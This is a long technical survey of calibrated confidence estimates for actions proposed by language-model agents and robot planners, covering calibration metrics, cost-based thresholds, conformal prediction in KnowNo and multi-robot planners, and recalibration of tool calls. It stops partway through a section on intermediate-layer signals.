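# Calibrated confidence for actions proposed by language models: methods and how well they hold up

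## What a confidence attached to a proposed action means

A language model generates text one token (usually a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. Software can connect the model to a browser, a command line, a code repository or a robot arm, and carry out the actions its text describes. The model and this software together are called an agent. Agents fill in forms, delete files and send messages, and some of the actions they propose are wrong. A confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a proposed action is right. Confidences are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the actions given a confidence of 0.8 turn out to be right. Software or a person can use calibrated confidences to decide which actions to let through.

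### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. The model receives a task and a description of the present state, say a shop's web page and an instruction to order a replacement filter. It proposes an action, such as a click on the search box. The surrounding software executes the click, the page changes, and the software returns an observation to the model: the new page, or an error message. The model then proposes again with everything so far in view, until it declares the task finished or exhausts its budget. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the record of such a run as

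τ = (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T)

where s₀ is the initial state, a_t the action at step t and o_t what came back from the environment. This full record is a trajectory. An action proposal is anything the model puts forward that someone can still stop, check or reject. A single click before execution qualifies, and so does a finished code patch that awaits acceptance.

A confidence estimate can inform decisions before a step, during a run, or before someone accepts a finished result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ask coding agents for the probability of success before, during and after a run, and each estimate informs a different decision. Before the run, the estimating model reads the task description and the repository but may not change or execute any code. Its estimate helps decide whether the attempt is worth the resources.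 During the run, it sees the partial trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and a low estimate could be a reason to end the attempt early or bring in a person. After the run, it inspects the repository with the patch in place, and its estimate could help decide whether to accept the patch automatically or send it for human review. In the paper's opening example, the patch fails even though the estimate is 72% before any code exists, 78% while the agent works and 92% for the finished patch. Another reviewer, told to look for problems, still gives 85%.

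When an agent is asked for its confidence can affect how informative the answer is. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares the confidence that agents stated at the last step of long runs with their average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points on correct trajectories and fell by 6 on incorrect ones, so the gap between the two widened late in the run, when most of the actions could no longer be undone.

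### Which event the number refers to

So far, "right" has meant several different things. Suppose that in the filter task, a human annotator typed the product name into the search box, and the agent proposes opening the "spare parts" menu. The proposal does not match the annotator's reference action, but it may still advance the task if the menu leads to the filter. The task can also fail after a good click, because whether the order goes through depends on many later steps. A confidence of 0.9 could refer to the probability that the action matches the reference, that it advances the task, or that the task succeeds, and it can be calibrated for one of these and badly off for the others.

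Step confidence is the estimated probability that one proposed action is right or advances the task. Task confidence is the estimated probability that the whole task will succeed or has succeeded, and it is not generally the product of the step confidences. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) aim to estimate step confidence by asking, before execution, whether an action will move the task forward. Scoring these estimates requires a label for each step, which is hard to assign. On recorded web and phone-screen tasks, they count a step as right if it matches the annotated reference, so every valid alternative is counted as an error.

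Whether a confidence is calibrated depends on which steps are labeled right. A language model judge relabeled the same steps, accepting a step if it served the same intent as the reference, explored harmlessly, or made some progress in the right direction. For an agent built on GPT-5.4, the share of steps labeled right rose from 19.4% under the reference labels to 31.7% under the judge's labels on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, and from 68.7% to 87.5% on AMEX, a collection of phone-screen tasks. A confidence of 0.875 on every AMEX step would be perfectly calibrated under the judge's labels but about 19 points overconfident under the reference labels.

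Real scores also moved, in both directions. On AMEX, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.199 to 0.104 for a score in which the model reasons before stating a number. It grew from 0.694 to 0.873 for a score computed from the probabilities of five sampled completions. The likely reason is that counting more steps as right makes high confidence look better and low confidence look worse. The judge's labels are not necessarily correct, however. Zeng and colleagues point out that the 74% to 82% agreement between the two sets of labels does not show which set is closer to real progress. A calibration figure for actions therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as success, and in particular how alternative ways of doing the same thing were labeled.

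### Four sources of confidence

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model states in words or figures when asked. In one prompt from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model sees a question with its own earlier answer and must choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), without giving reasons. If a prompt offers only words, they have to be converted into numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They either took the values from a survey of 123 people or measured how often the model was right when it used each expression. Verbalised confidence works with any model that returns text and adds almost no computation per step. However, the stated number is itself generated text, and Lin and colleagues report from the literature that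 such numbers tend to be high and round.

A token-probability score is computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it produced. If a shell command has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and their geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length, is about 0.71. Both figures measure how expected the wording was, not how likely the command is to work, so a model that hesitates between two equally good wordings gets a low score. A variant called P(True) avoids part of this problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the score. These scores all require access to token probabilities, which the providers of many commercial models do not offer.

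Sampling consistency means sending the model the same request several times, with some randomness in the generation, and using the share of samples that agree as the confidence. If four of five samples propose the same click, that click gets a confidence of 0.8. The method needs only the model's output, but it takes several model calls per decision and a rule for when two samples count as the same. For answers in words, another model can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Actions are harder to compare. Lin and colleagues observe that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to an outside service may return different results because the service has changed in between.

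A learned calibrator is a separate function, fitted on past outcomes, that turns raw signals into a probability. One standard form, Platt scaling, takes a raw score s and returns

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

with a and b chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of cases whose outcomes are known. If an agent was right on 60% of the occasions when it said 0.9, a calibrator fitted on those occasions will map 0.9 to somewhere near 0.6. Richer versions take in several signals at once, including the model's internal activations. All of them need labelled outcomes, and these have to resemble the cases on which the calibrator will later run. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling also leaves the order of the proposals untouched. It can move every number to a more honest level and still be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one if the raw score could not.

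Most of these methods come from question answering. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, provided the lettered options were visible in the prompt. They also trained an extra output layer to estimate, before the model answers, the probability that it will get a question right, which they call P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia, this predictor could partly distinguish the arithmetic, code and story-completion problems the model would solve from those it would not, but its probabilities on these tasks were poorly calibrated.

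Tian and colleagues tested models further trained on human preferences and found that the probabilities the models stated were often better calibrated than the frequency of the most common answer among ten samples. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.024 for the stated probability and 0.078 for the sampled frequency. On questions about popular misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445, so even the stated probability was too far off to rely on.

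Calibration results on trivia questions may not carry over to actions. The answer to a question already exists when the model gives its confidence, but the value of an action depends on a change in the environment that hasn't happened yet. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a shell command that is well formed and relevant to the task but fails because a file or a permission is missing. The model's own probabilities may not reflect the missing file. Lin and colleagues add that an agent conditions each step on its own earlier output, so one mistake spreads into later decisions. They also note that feedback may arrive only at the end of the run, which leaves individual steps without labels to calibrate against. The methods may still work on actions, but their record on trivia is weak evidence that they do, so the evidence has to come from experiments with agents.

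### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

For n proposals, cᵢ is the confidence in proposal i, and yᵢ is its outcome, which is 1 if the proposal is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts proposals into groups (bins) with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

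ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |success rateₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of proposals in group m. Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, again with lower values better:

Brier = (1/n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the level of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right proposal has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

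AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0) + ½ · Pr(cᵢ = cⱼ | yᵢ = 1, yⱼ = 0)

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

If seven of ten proposals are right, the base rate, which is the share of all proposals that succeed, is 0.7. A score that gives every proposal 0.7 puts them all in one group, whose mean confidence equals its success rate, so the ECE is 0. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for each right proposal and 0.7² = 0.49 for each wrong one, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong proposal are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

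Another score gives 0.9 to the seven right proposals and 0.4 to the three wrong ones. The gap between confidence and success rate is 0.1 in the first group, where every proposal succeeds, and 0.4 in the second, where none do. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.055, and the AUROC is 1. The table adds a third score, from an agent that gives every proposal 0.95.

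| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 to the seven right, 0.4 to the three wrong | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 0.95 to all ten | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |

The flat 0.7 has the best ECE of the three, but it gives every proposal the same score, so it can't help choose among them, and no calibrator can fix that. The score with an ECE of 0.19 separates right proposals from wrong ones without error, and a learned calibrator could correct its values by mapping 0.9 towards 1 and 0.4 towards 0. Calibration is thus separate from discrimination, the ability to rank right proposals above wrong ones, and a low ECE by itself is no evidence of discrimination. This is well known, and Tian and colleagues note in a footnote that a system which guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% has perfect ECE.

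The Brier score depends on both properties. In a standard decomposition, it equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well the confidence separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by the base rate. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 for the flat 0.7 and 0.055 − 0.21 + 0.21 for the separating score. The last term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks. Where only 20% of proposals succeed, a flat 0.2 scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is better than the 0.21 for the flat 0.7, although it is no more informative.

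ECE also depends on how predictions are grouped. If all ten proposals of the separating score go into one group, the mean confidence is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.7, so the ECE drops from 0.19 to 0.05 because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while others divide the confidence scale into equal intervals. Lin and colleagues cite work in which such choices changed the ranking of methods. Small differences in ECE between two papers, or between two methods tested on a few hundred steps, deserve little weight.

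### From a confidence to a decision

Whether 0.8 is high enough to act on depends on what is at stake. Suppose a right action gains 1, a wrong one loses 9, and not acting brings 0. With probability p of being right, the expected value of acting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. In general, with a gain g and a loss ℓ, the threshold is ℓ / (g + ℓ). Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, run the same calculation in reverse to design tests. They announce a confidence target t in the instructions, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering pays exactly when the probability of being correct exceeds t. A target of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints 2, where its own formula gives 3.) They propose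 adding such targets to established tests, among them SWE-bench, which scores software patches.

How well the rule works depends on the confidence it uses. Suppose an agent reports 0.95 for every action but is right 70% of the time. If the reported confidence were correct, each action would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 on average, so the software executes them all. The true average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 per action. A calibrated confidence of 0.7 for every action would have stopped them all and lost nothing. The separating score from the table equals the threshold of 0.9 for all seven right proposals. Recalibrating the score, or using past outcomes to set the threshold at, say, 0.65, lets those seven through and stops the other three, for a gain of 0.7 per proposal. A threshold derived from costs therefore works as intended only when the confidence is calibrated, while the potential gain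 from any threshold depends on discrimination, or how well the confidence separates right actions from wrong ones.

A single confidence threshold will rarely suit all of an agent's actions. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be. If the wrong file means a loss of 0.1, the wrong email a loss of 9, and the right action a gain of 1 in either case, the thresholds are about 0.09 and 0.9. A confidence of 0.8 is then enough to open the file but not to send the email. If handing the decision to a person means a loss of 0.5, sending the email becomes the better choice from 0.85 upwards. Over a long run, two situations with equal risk can also differ in how easily the agent recovers from an error. The choice then depends on the difference in expected result between intervening and carrying on, which can't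 be worked out from a probability of failure alone.

Someone or something also has to apply the threshold, and this can be the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training a model to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt, without an external rule to convert estimates into decisions. It also reports that a similar earlier attempt did not produce distinct behaviour for different targets. When the confidence is separate from the model's own choice, the software around the agent can apply the threshold, and people can change it without retraining anything.

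Selective execution means carrying out only the proposals above a confidence threshold and stopping or referring the rest. Raising the threshold reduces the share of proposals carried out, and it should raise the share of these that are right, provided that right proposals tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. On the recorded Mind2Web steps, where 19.4% of GPT-5.4's proposals matched the reference, Zeng and colleagues held back the half with the lowest confidence. With their own method, which shows the estimating model similar past actions and their outcomes, 28.8% of the remaining proposals were right. With a token-probability score, 12.4% were right. That score had an AUROC of 0.34 on these steps, meaning it ranked wrong proposals above right ones more often than not, so a filter built on it would have stopped more right proposals than it let through. The test replayed recorded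 steps, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done next if it had been stopped.

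## A robot planner that asks for help when several actions remain plausible

A language model's probabilities for its candidate actions are often miscalibrated, which makes a threshold derived from costs unreliable. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, instead set the threshold using past cases, a method called conformal prediction. They collect a few hundred situations with a known right action, check the probability the model gave that action in each, and set the threshold low enough for a chosen share of those probabilities to reach it. With their planner, KnowNo, the robot acts if exactly one candidate action reaches the threshold and otherwise asks a person. KnowNo ran on models that are now several generations old, but later conformal planners build on it.

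### A plan as a multiple-choice question

In the paper's main example, a person tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the probability of the sentence describing the next step were used as the confidence, longer descriptions would score lower even when the action was equally good.

KnowNo avoids this with two prompts. The first contains a text description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and the model writes four candidate actions that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order and labels the options A to E. In the second prompt, the software asks the model for the single letter of the correct option. It then scales the model's probabilities for the five letters to sum to 1 and uses them as the confidences.

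To test the effect of the format, Ren and colleagues ran the same conformal procedure with sentence probabilities in place of letter probabilities. On simulated tasks with a vague number in the instruction ("a few blocks"), where the options differed most in length, the robot asked for help in 79% of cases with letter probabilities and in all cases with sentence probabilities. On tasks with vague object names, the rates were 18% and 32%. Correcting the sentence probabilities for length did not lower their rates (100% and 36%), so the multiple-choice format may improve the model's confidences in ways other than removing the effect of length.

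### Deriving the cutoff

Conformal prediction needs n calibration cases, drawn from the same distribution as the tasks the robot will meet, and a person has to mark the correct option in each. If the model gave the correct option of case i the probability pᵢ, the score of that case is

sᵢ = 1 − pᵢ

A high score means that the model gave little probability to the right answer. For an allowed error rate e, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where

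k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − e)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 400 calibration cases and an allowed error rate of 0.15, (n + 1)(1 − e) is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the cutoff is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.72, every option with a probability of at least 0.28 stays in the set. If the model gives the five options probabilities of 0.55, 0.31, 0.10, 0.04 and nearly 0, the first two stay and the robot asks for help. If the probabilities were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 and nearly 0, only the first would stay and the robot would act.

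The correct option of the new case stays in the set exactly when its own score is no higher than q. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they come, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that its rank is k or lower is therefore k / (n + 1), and ties can only raise the chance that the correct option stays. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − e),

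Pr(correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − e

In the example, the probability is 341/401, or just over 0.85.

This argument does not assume that the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model gives each of the five options 0.2 in every case. All calibration scores are then 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and all five options stay, so the guarantee holds and the robot asks every time. Better discrimination does not change the guaranteed coverage (the share of cases whose set contains the right option), but it allows smaller sets and fewer questions. Ren and colleagues point out that the sets are as small as possible on average if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Even then, the robot may not ask for help as rarely as possible, because the number of requests depends on how often exactly one option remains.

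### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal sets to debates among several language models, says such coverage holds for the population, not for each instance. A robot uses one fixed calibration set, so its true coverage may be below 85%. With 400 cases and e = 0.15, about one calibration set in a hundred gives a true coverage below roughly 81%.

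Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly than the target requires. For a continuous score, the true coverage across calibration sets follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − v and v, where v is (n + 1) times the error rate used for calibration, rounded down. They lower that error rate until 99% of calibration sets would give at least the target coverage. With 400 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the error rate must fall to about 0.11, which moves the cutoff from the 341st to about the 357th smallest score, so the robot asks for help more often.

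Neither version gives the probability that the robot's proposed action is right, or bounds the error rate among the actions it carries out alone. Suppose that in 100 tasks the robot asks for help 60 times, always with the right option in the set, and acts alone 40 times, 15 of them wrongly. Coverage is 85%, but only 25 of the 40 unsupervised actions, or 62.5%, are right. That share matters most for selective execution. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish conformal coverage from selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Selective prediction can limit the risk of error under suitable assumptions about the calibration and test data.

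The coverage guarantee extends to task completion only if the person always helps correctly and the calibration cases still resemble the tasks in use. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that the person always helps correctly. In KnowNo, the person picks the right option from the set, supplies the action if "not listed" is correct, and halts the robot if the right option is missing. If the right option is missing, the task therefore stops when the robot asks for help, but the robot takes a wrong action when only one option remains. The guarantee counts both as the same failure, although leaving a metal bowl in a running microwave is clearly worse than stopping.

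### Several steps and several acceptable actions

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps of one run are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs rather than single steps. Each calibration case is a sequence of situations that the robot reaches by taking the right action at every step, together with those actions. Its score is 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. For example, if the right actions had probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.7. Ren and colleagues then set the cutoff from these scores as before.

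The robot can build its set one step at a time, without seeing future situations. The lowest probability in a sequence is at least 1 − q exactly when every probability in it is, so applying the same cutoff at each step gives the set that the robot would have computed from the whole run. As long as the set contains the right action, the robot takes that action, alone or with help, and the run continues like those in the calibration data. Once the set leaves out the right action, the run may stop resembling the calibration data, but it already counts as a failure in the bound.

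This addresses a problem that Lin and colleagues raise for agents in general, namely that better calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the trajectory, because it ignores the dependence between steps. But longer runs tend to have a lower minimum probability, so Ren and colleagues' threshold falls and more options stay in the set at every step. Someone also has to specify the correct actions for whole runs, which is much easier for sorting three objects than for an open-ended task on the web.

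Often more than one action is acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and both a Coke and a Sprite are on the table. For calibration, Ren and colleagues treat the most probable acceptable option as the correct one, and the guarantee applies to that option. Over several steps, the acceptable sequences of actions form a tree, and the calibration follows the branch with the most probable acceptable action at each fork. A person who helps must follow the same branch, so the robot lists the options in order of probability and asks the person to choose the most probable acceptable one. The robot may still ask unnecessarily, because if the Coke and the Sprite both pass the threshold, it asks which to bring even though either would do.

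### Tests in simulation and on real robots

In simulated tests, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table, following instructions with vague object names, numbers or positions. The planner used PaLM-2L, a Google language model. Ren and colleagues calibrated it on 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label (four hours for tasks with several steps). They aimed for 85% success and ran 200 trials for each combination of method and type of vagueness.

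"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with several simpler rules. Simple Set adds options from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the target, using the model's probabilities without calibrating them. Ensemble Set does the same with the frequencies of answers across 20 versions of the prompt. Prompt Set prompts the model to list the options that could be right, and Binary prompts it to state whether it is certain or uncertain. No Help always carries out the most probable option.

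KnowNo came closest to the target overall, and the other methods missed the target by more as the instructions became vaguer. At some success levels, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set. Ensemble Set did well at moderate targets but required 20 times the computation. It also sometimes gave the correct option a frequency of zero, so setting a stricter target eventually stopped improving success.

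In the hardware tests, one robot arm sorted three toy foods by a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75%. A mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects, with a target of 85%. Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to reach the same planning success as KnowNo in simulation, so that the help rates could be compared fairly. The table gives the share of steps with help for sorting and the share of tasks with help for the kitchen.

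| Test | Method | Plan right | Task completed | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No Help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reduced help by 14 percentage points in both tests, but its robots still needed help often. In the sorting test, the arm asked at least once in 92% of trials. That test had only 50 trials per method, so the 74% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, and its closeness to the target is weak evidence for the guarantee.

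In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of the tasks, above the target, but the robot completed only 76%. Conformal prediction covered the choice of action, not its execution. Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the guarantee assumes the text describes the scene correctly and the robot can carry out what the planner chooses. The kitchen robot acted without help in 33% of the tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among those it carried out without help, only 20 of every 33 such plans were right. The true share is probably higher, but the guarantee does not rule out this worst case.

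The planner asked for help more often when the model's probabilities were poor. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B, regardless of which options they labelled. Its planning success rate still reached 87%, but the planner asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when using PaLM-2L.

### Teams of robots and later conformal planners

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each of 15 robots can choose among 28 actions, a single multiple-choice question for the whole team has about 5 × 10²¹ options. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose one after another instead. Each robot's prompt contains the choices made so far, and its prediction set is drawn from only its own 28 actions. As in KnowNo, the calibration treats the whole series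 of choices as a single sequence.

Wang and colleagues tested the planner on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5, planning success was 94.6% at a 90% target and 96.6% at a 95% target, and the robots needed help with 4.4% and 8.1% of their decisions. Wang and colleagues used only 30 calibration sequences per mission. By the rank argument, 30 sequences should give a success rate of 30/31, or 96.8%, at the 95% target. With Llama-2-7b, a smaller model, the robots needed help with 25% and 40% of their decisions at the same targets.

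Computing the joint version was still feasible for two robots. With Llama-3-8b and a target of 90%, the joint planner had a help rate of 30% and took 24 minutes per plan, while the sequential one had a help rate of 8% and took 4 minutes. Having the model propose a short list of joint actions takes less computation, but for ten robots the list contained a valid action at only 20% of planning steps.

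A robot with several options left can also ask the team to choose again in a different order before it asks a person for help. This left a single option in two of the five missions examined. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration runs also vary the order. However, repeating the choice until one option remains favours orders that produce small sets, and random orders in the calibration data do not reproduce that selection. The success rates above come from tests without such retries, so they do not show whether the guarantee holds when retries are used.

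Because the guarantee holds for any model, later work has focused on how much help the planner needs. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner's language model to account for the conformal step, so that a single option remains more often, and then applies conformal prediction as before. It reports that the planner needs substantially less help than after other kinds of fine-tuning. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) adjusts the threshold continually while the agent is still learning its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. It guarantees the target coverage only in the long run, and only if the policy stabilizes, so early actions have no comparable protection.

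If no option reaches the threshold, as when all five have a probability of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.28, the set is empty. KnowNo treats this like any other request for help, but the system in *From Debate to Decision* flags it as an anomaly. That system acts automatically when the set contains one option and refers the decision to a person when it contains several.

### Robot models that can't be asked

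In KnowNo, a language model chooses the action and a separate controller moves the arm. A vision-language-action model does both, taking camera images and an instruction and returning motor commands. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) explains why the usual ways of obtaining a confidence estimate don't suit these models. They lack a language model's flexible text interface, so they can't be expected to answer questions about their own confidence. Repeating a whole task to compare the attempts may also be impossible with a physical robot, because some actions, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone.

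However, many of these models represent movements as tokens. OpenVLA, for example, produces seven tokens per movement, one for each dimension, including the gripper. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the robot moves and use the result as the model's confidence that it will complete the task. The models are trained to predict the next movement, not the outcome of the task, so it is an open question whether this confidence matches success rates.

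They tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 trials for each combination of model and task group. Compressed versions of OpenVLA brought the total to 22 combinations. The last column of the table gives the Brier score of a flat confidence equal to the success rate, calculated as in the earlier example of ten proposals.

| Model and task group | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of flat confidence |
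|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were usually better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often, but high success did not ensure good calibration. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial trials but had an ECE of 0.162. Its confidence was mostly too low, since overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of that error when only 2.8% of the trials failed.

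The flat confidence has the better Brier score in all 22 combinations. Nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but a modest number of trials would give a fair estimate. In a related comparison, Zollo and Zemel replaced each trial's confidence with the average for its model and task group, and the Brier score generally changed little. So before the first movement, these confidences are at best weak predictors of which trials will succeed. A low ECE, such as MolmoAct's 0.046, mainly reflects an average confidence close to the success rate.

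Two lightweight corrections helped somewhat. In the first, another language model rewrites the instruction in 20 ways, and the software averages the resulting confidences while the robot follows the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE on the Spatial tasks from 0.088 to 0.053, but hardly changed ECE for the other models. The second fits a separate Platt scaling to each dimension of movement, because calibration error differs by up to a factor of two between dimensions. This reduced ECE by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single fit.

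Waiting until about halfway through a task also improved OpenVLA's calibration sharply, but after that it levelled off or worsened. The gap in confidence between successful and failed trials tended to be widest around the middle. Near the end, a model can give high probability to its next movement even though the bottle is already on the floor. By contrast, *Last Step Matters* found that the gap widened late in the run for language agents that stated their confidence. This is probably because an agent stating its confidence in the whole task can take a failure like the fallen bottle into account, while a token probability concerns only the next movement.

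Averaging the confidences from all steps so far improved the Brier score but generally worsened ECE. Failed trials received lower values, but these were still much too high. A calibrator fitted on outcomes might correct them.

All of these tests took place in simulation, on tasks close to the training data and with models that produce tokens. Many newer robot models generate continuous movements and have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (2026) scores how closely a model's internal representations match those from successful demonstrations, then uses task outcomes to turn the score into a probability. Its tests include real robots. *CalVLA* (2026) uses task outcomes to train the model's own action confidence, without a separate detector. *SAFECAST* (2026) returns to conformal prediction and compares a failure score with a threshold that varies during the task. It trains the failure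 detector on altered versions of tasks to make it more robust when conditions change.

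## Tool calls: calibrators fitted to past outcomes, and the effect of the tool itself

Zollo and Zemel corrected their robot models' confidence with curves fitted to the outcomes of earlier trials. This method, called post-hoc recalibration, suits tool calls well. A tool call is text that names a function and its arguments, such as a weather service and a city, and the software around the model executes it. Agents make many such calls, and recalibration needs only a log of past calls that records each one's confidence and whether it was right.

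### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Suppose an agent gave ten calls a confidence of 0.5, and two of them were right. It gave ten others a confidence of 0.9, and six of those were right. Platt scaling chooses the parameters a and b of its logistic curve to make these outcomes as probable as possible. With only two different scores, the curve can pass through both success rates, which gives a ≈ 4.48 and b ≈ −3.63. A raw score of 0.5 then becomes 0.2, and 0.9 becomes 0.6. A score of 0.7, which the agent has not given before, becomes 0.38.

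On these 20 calls, the ECE drops from 0.3 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.20. The AUROC stays at 0.71 because a is positive, so the curve is strictly increasing and keeps the calls in the same order. The Brier score is not much better than the 0.24 obtained by giving every call a confidence of 0.4, because the two confidence scores only weakly separate right calls from wrong ones.

Moving the threshold on the raw scores would lead to the same decisions. On this curve, a calibrated threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0.81. But with calibrated probabilities, the software can set the threshold from the stakes of each call, without retuning for every ratio of harm to benefit. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct call does good, the threshold is 0.9, which corresponds to an impossible raw score of 1.30. This agent's highest possible calibrated value is 0.70,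 so at those stakes recalibration prevents losses only by blocking every call.

Isotonic regression fits the step function closest to the outcomes, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It does not assume an S-shaped curve. The table shows the fit for 40 calls, ten at each level of raw confidence.

| Raw confidence | Right out of ten | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
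| 0.6 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.70 |

The success rate is lower at confidence 0.8 than at 0.7, so the method pools these two groups and gives both their joint rate of 9 in 20. The ECE again drops from 0.3 to 0. The two groups now tie, so the function is not strictly increasing and the AUROC changes slightly, from 0.68 to 0.69. If the dip was due to chance, the tie will somewhat reduce discrimination on new calls.

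Isotonic regression can fit any pattern in which the success rate rises with the score, but it needs more data than the two-parameter Platt scaling, especially at the ends of the scale. If the three calls with the highest scores all succeed, it assigns a probability of 1, and the software would then accept such calls however harmful an error would be. Three calls that each have a 70% chance of being right will all succeed 34% of the time. Because a calibrator can fit chance results like this, an ECE of 0 on the calls used for fitting is no evidence that it works, so the experiments below test on separate data.

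### Signals from the model's intermediate layers

To find calls worth making when the stakes are high, a calibrator needs information that the raw score lacks. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) look for this information inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the earlier layers, which gives a preliminary version of the text at each one.

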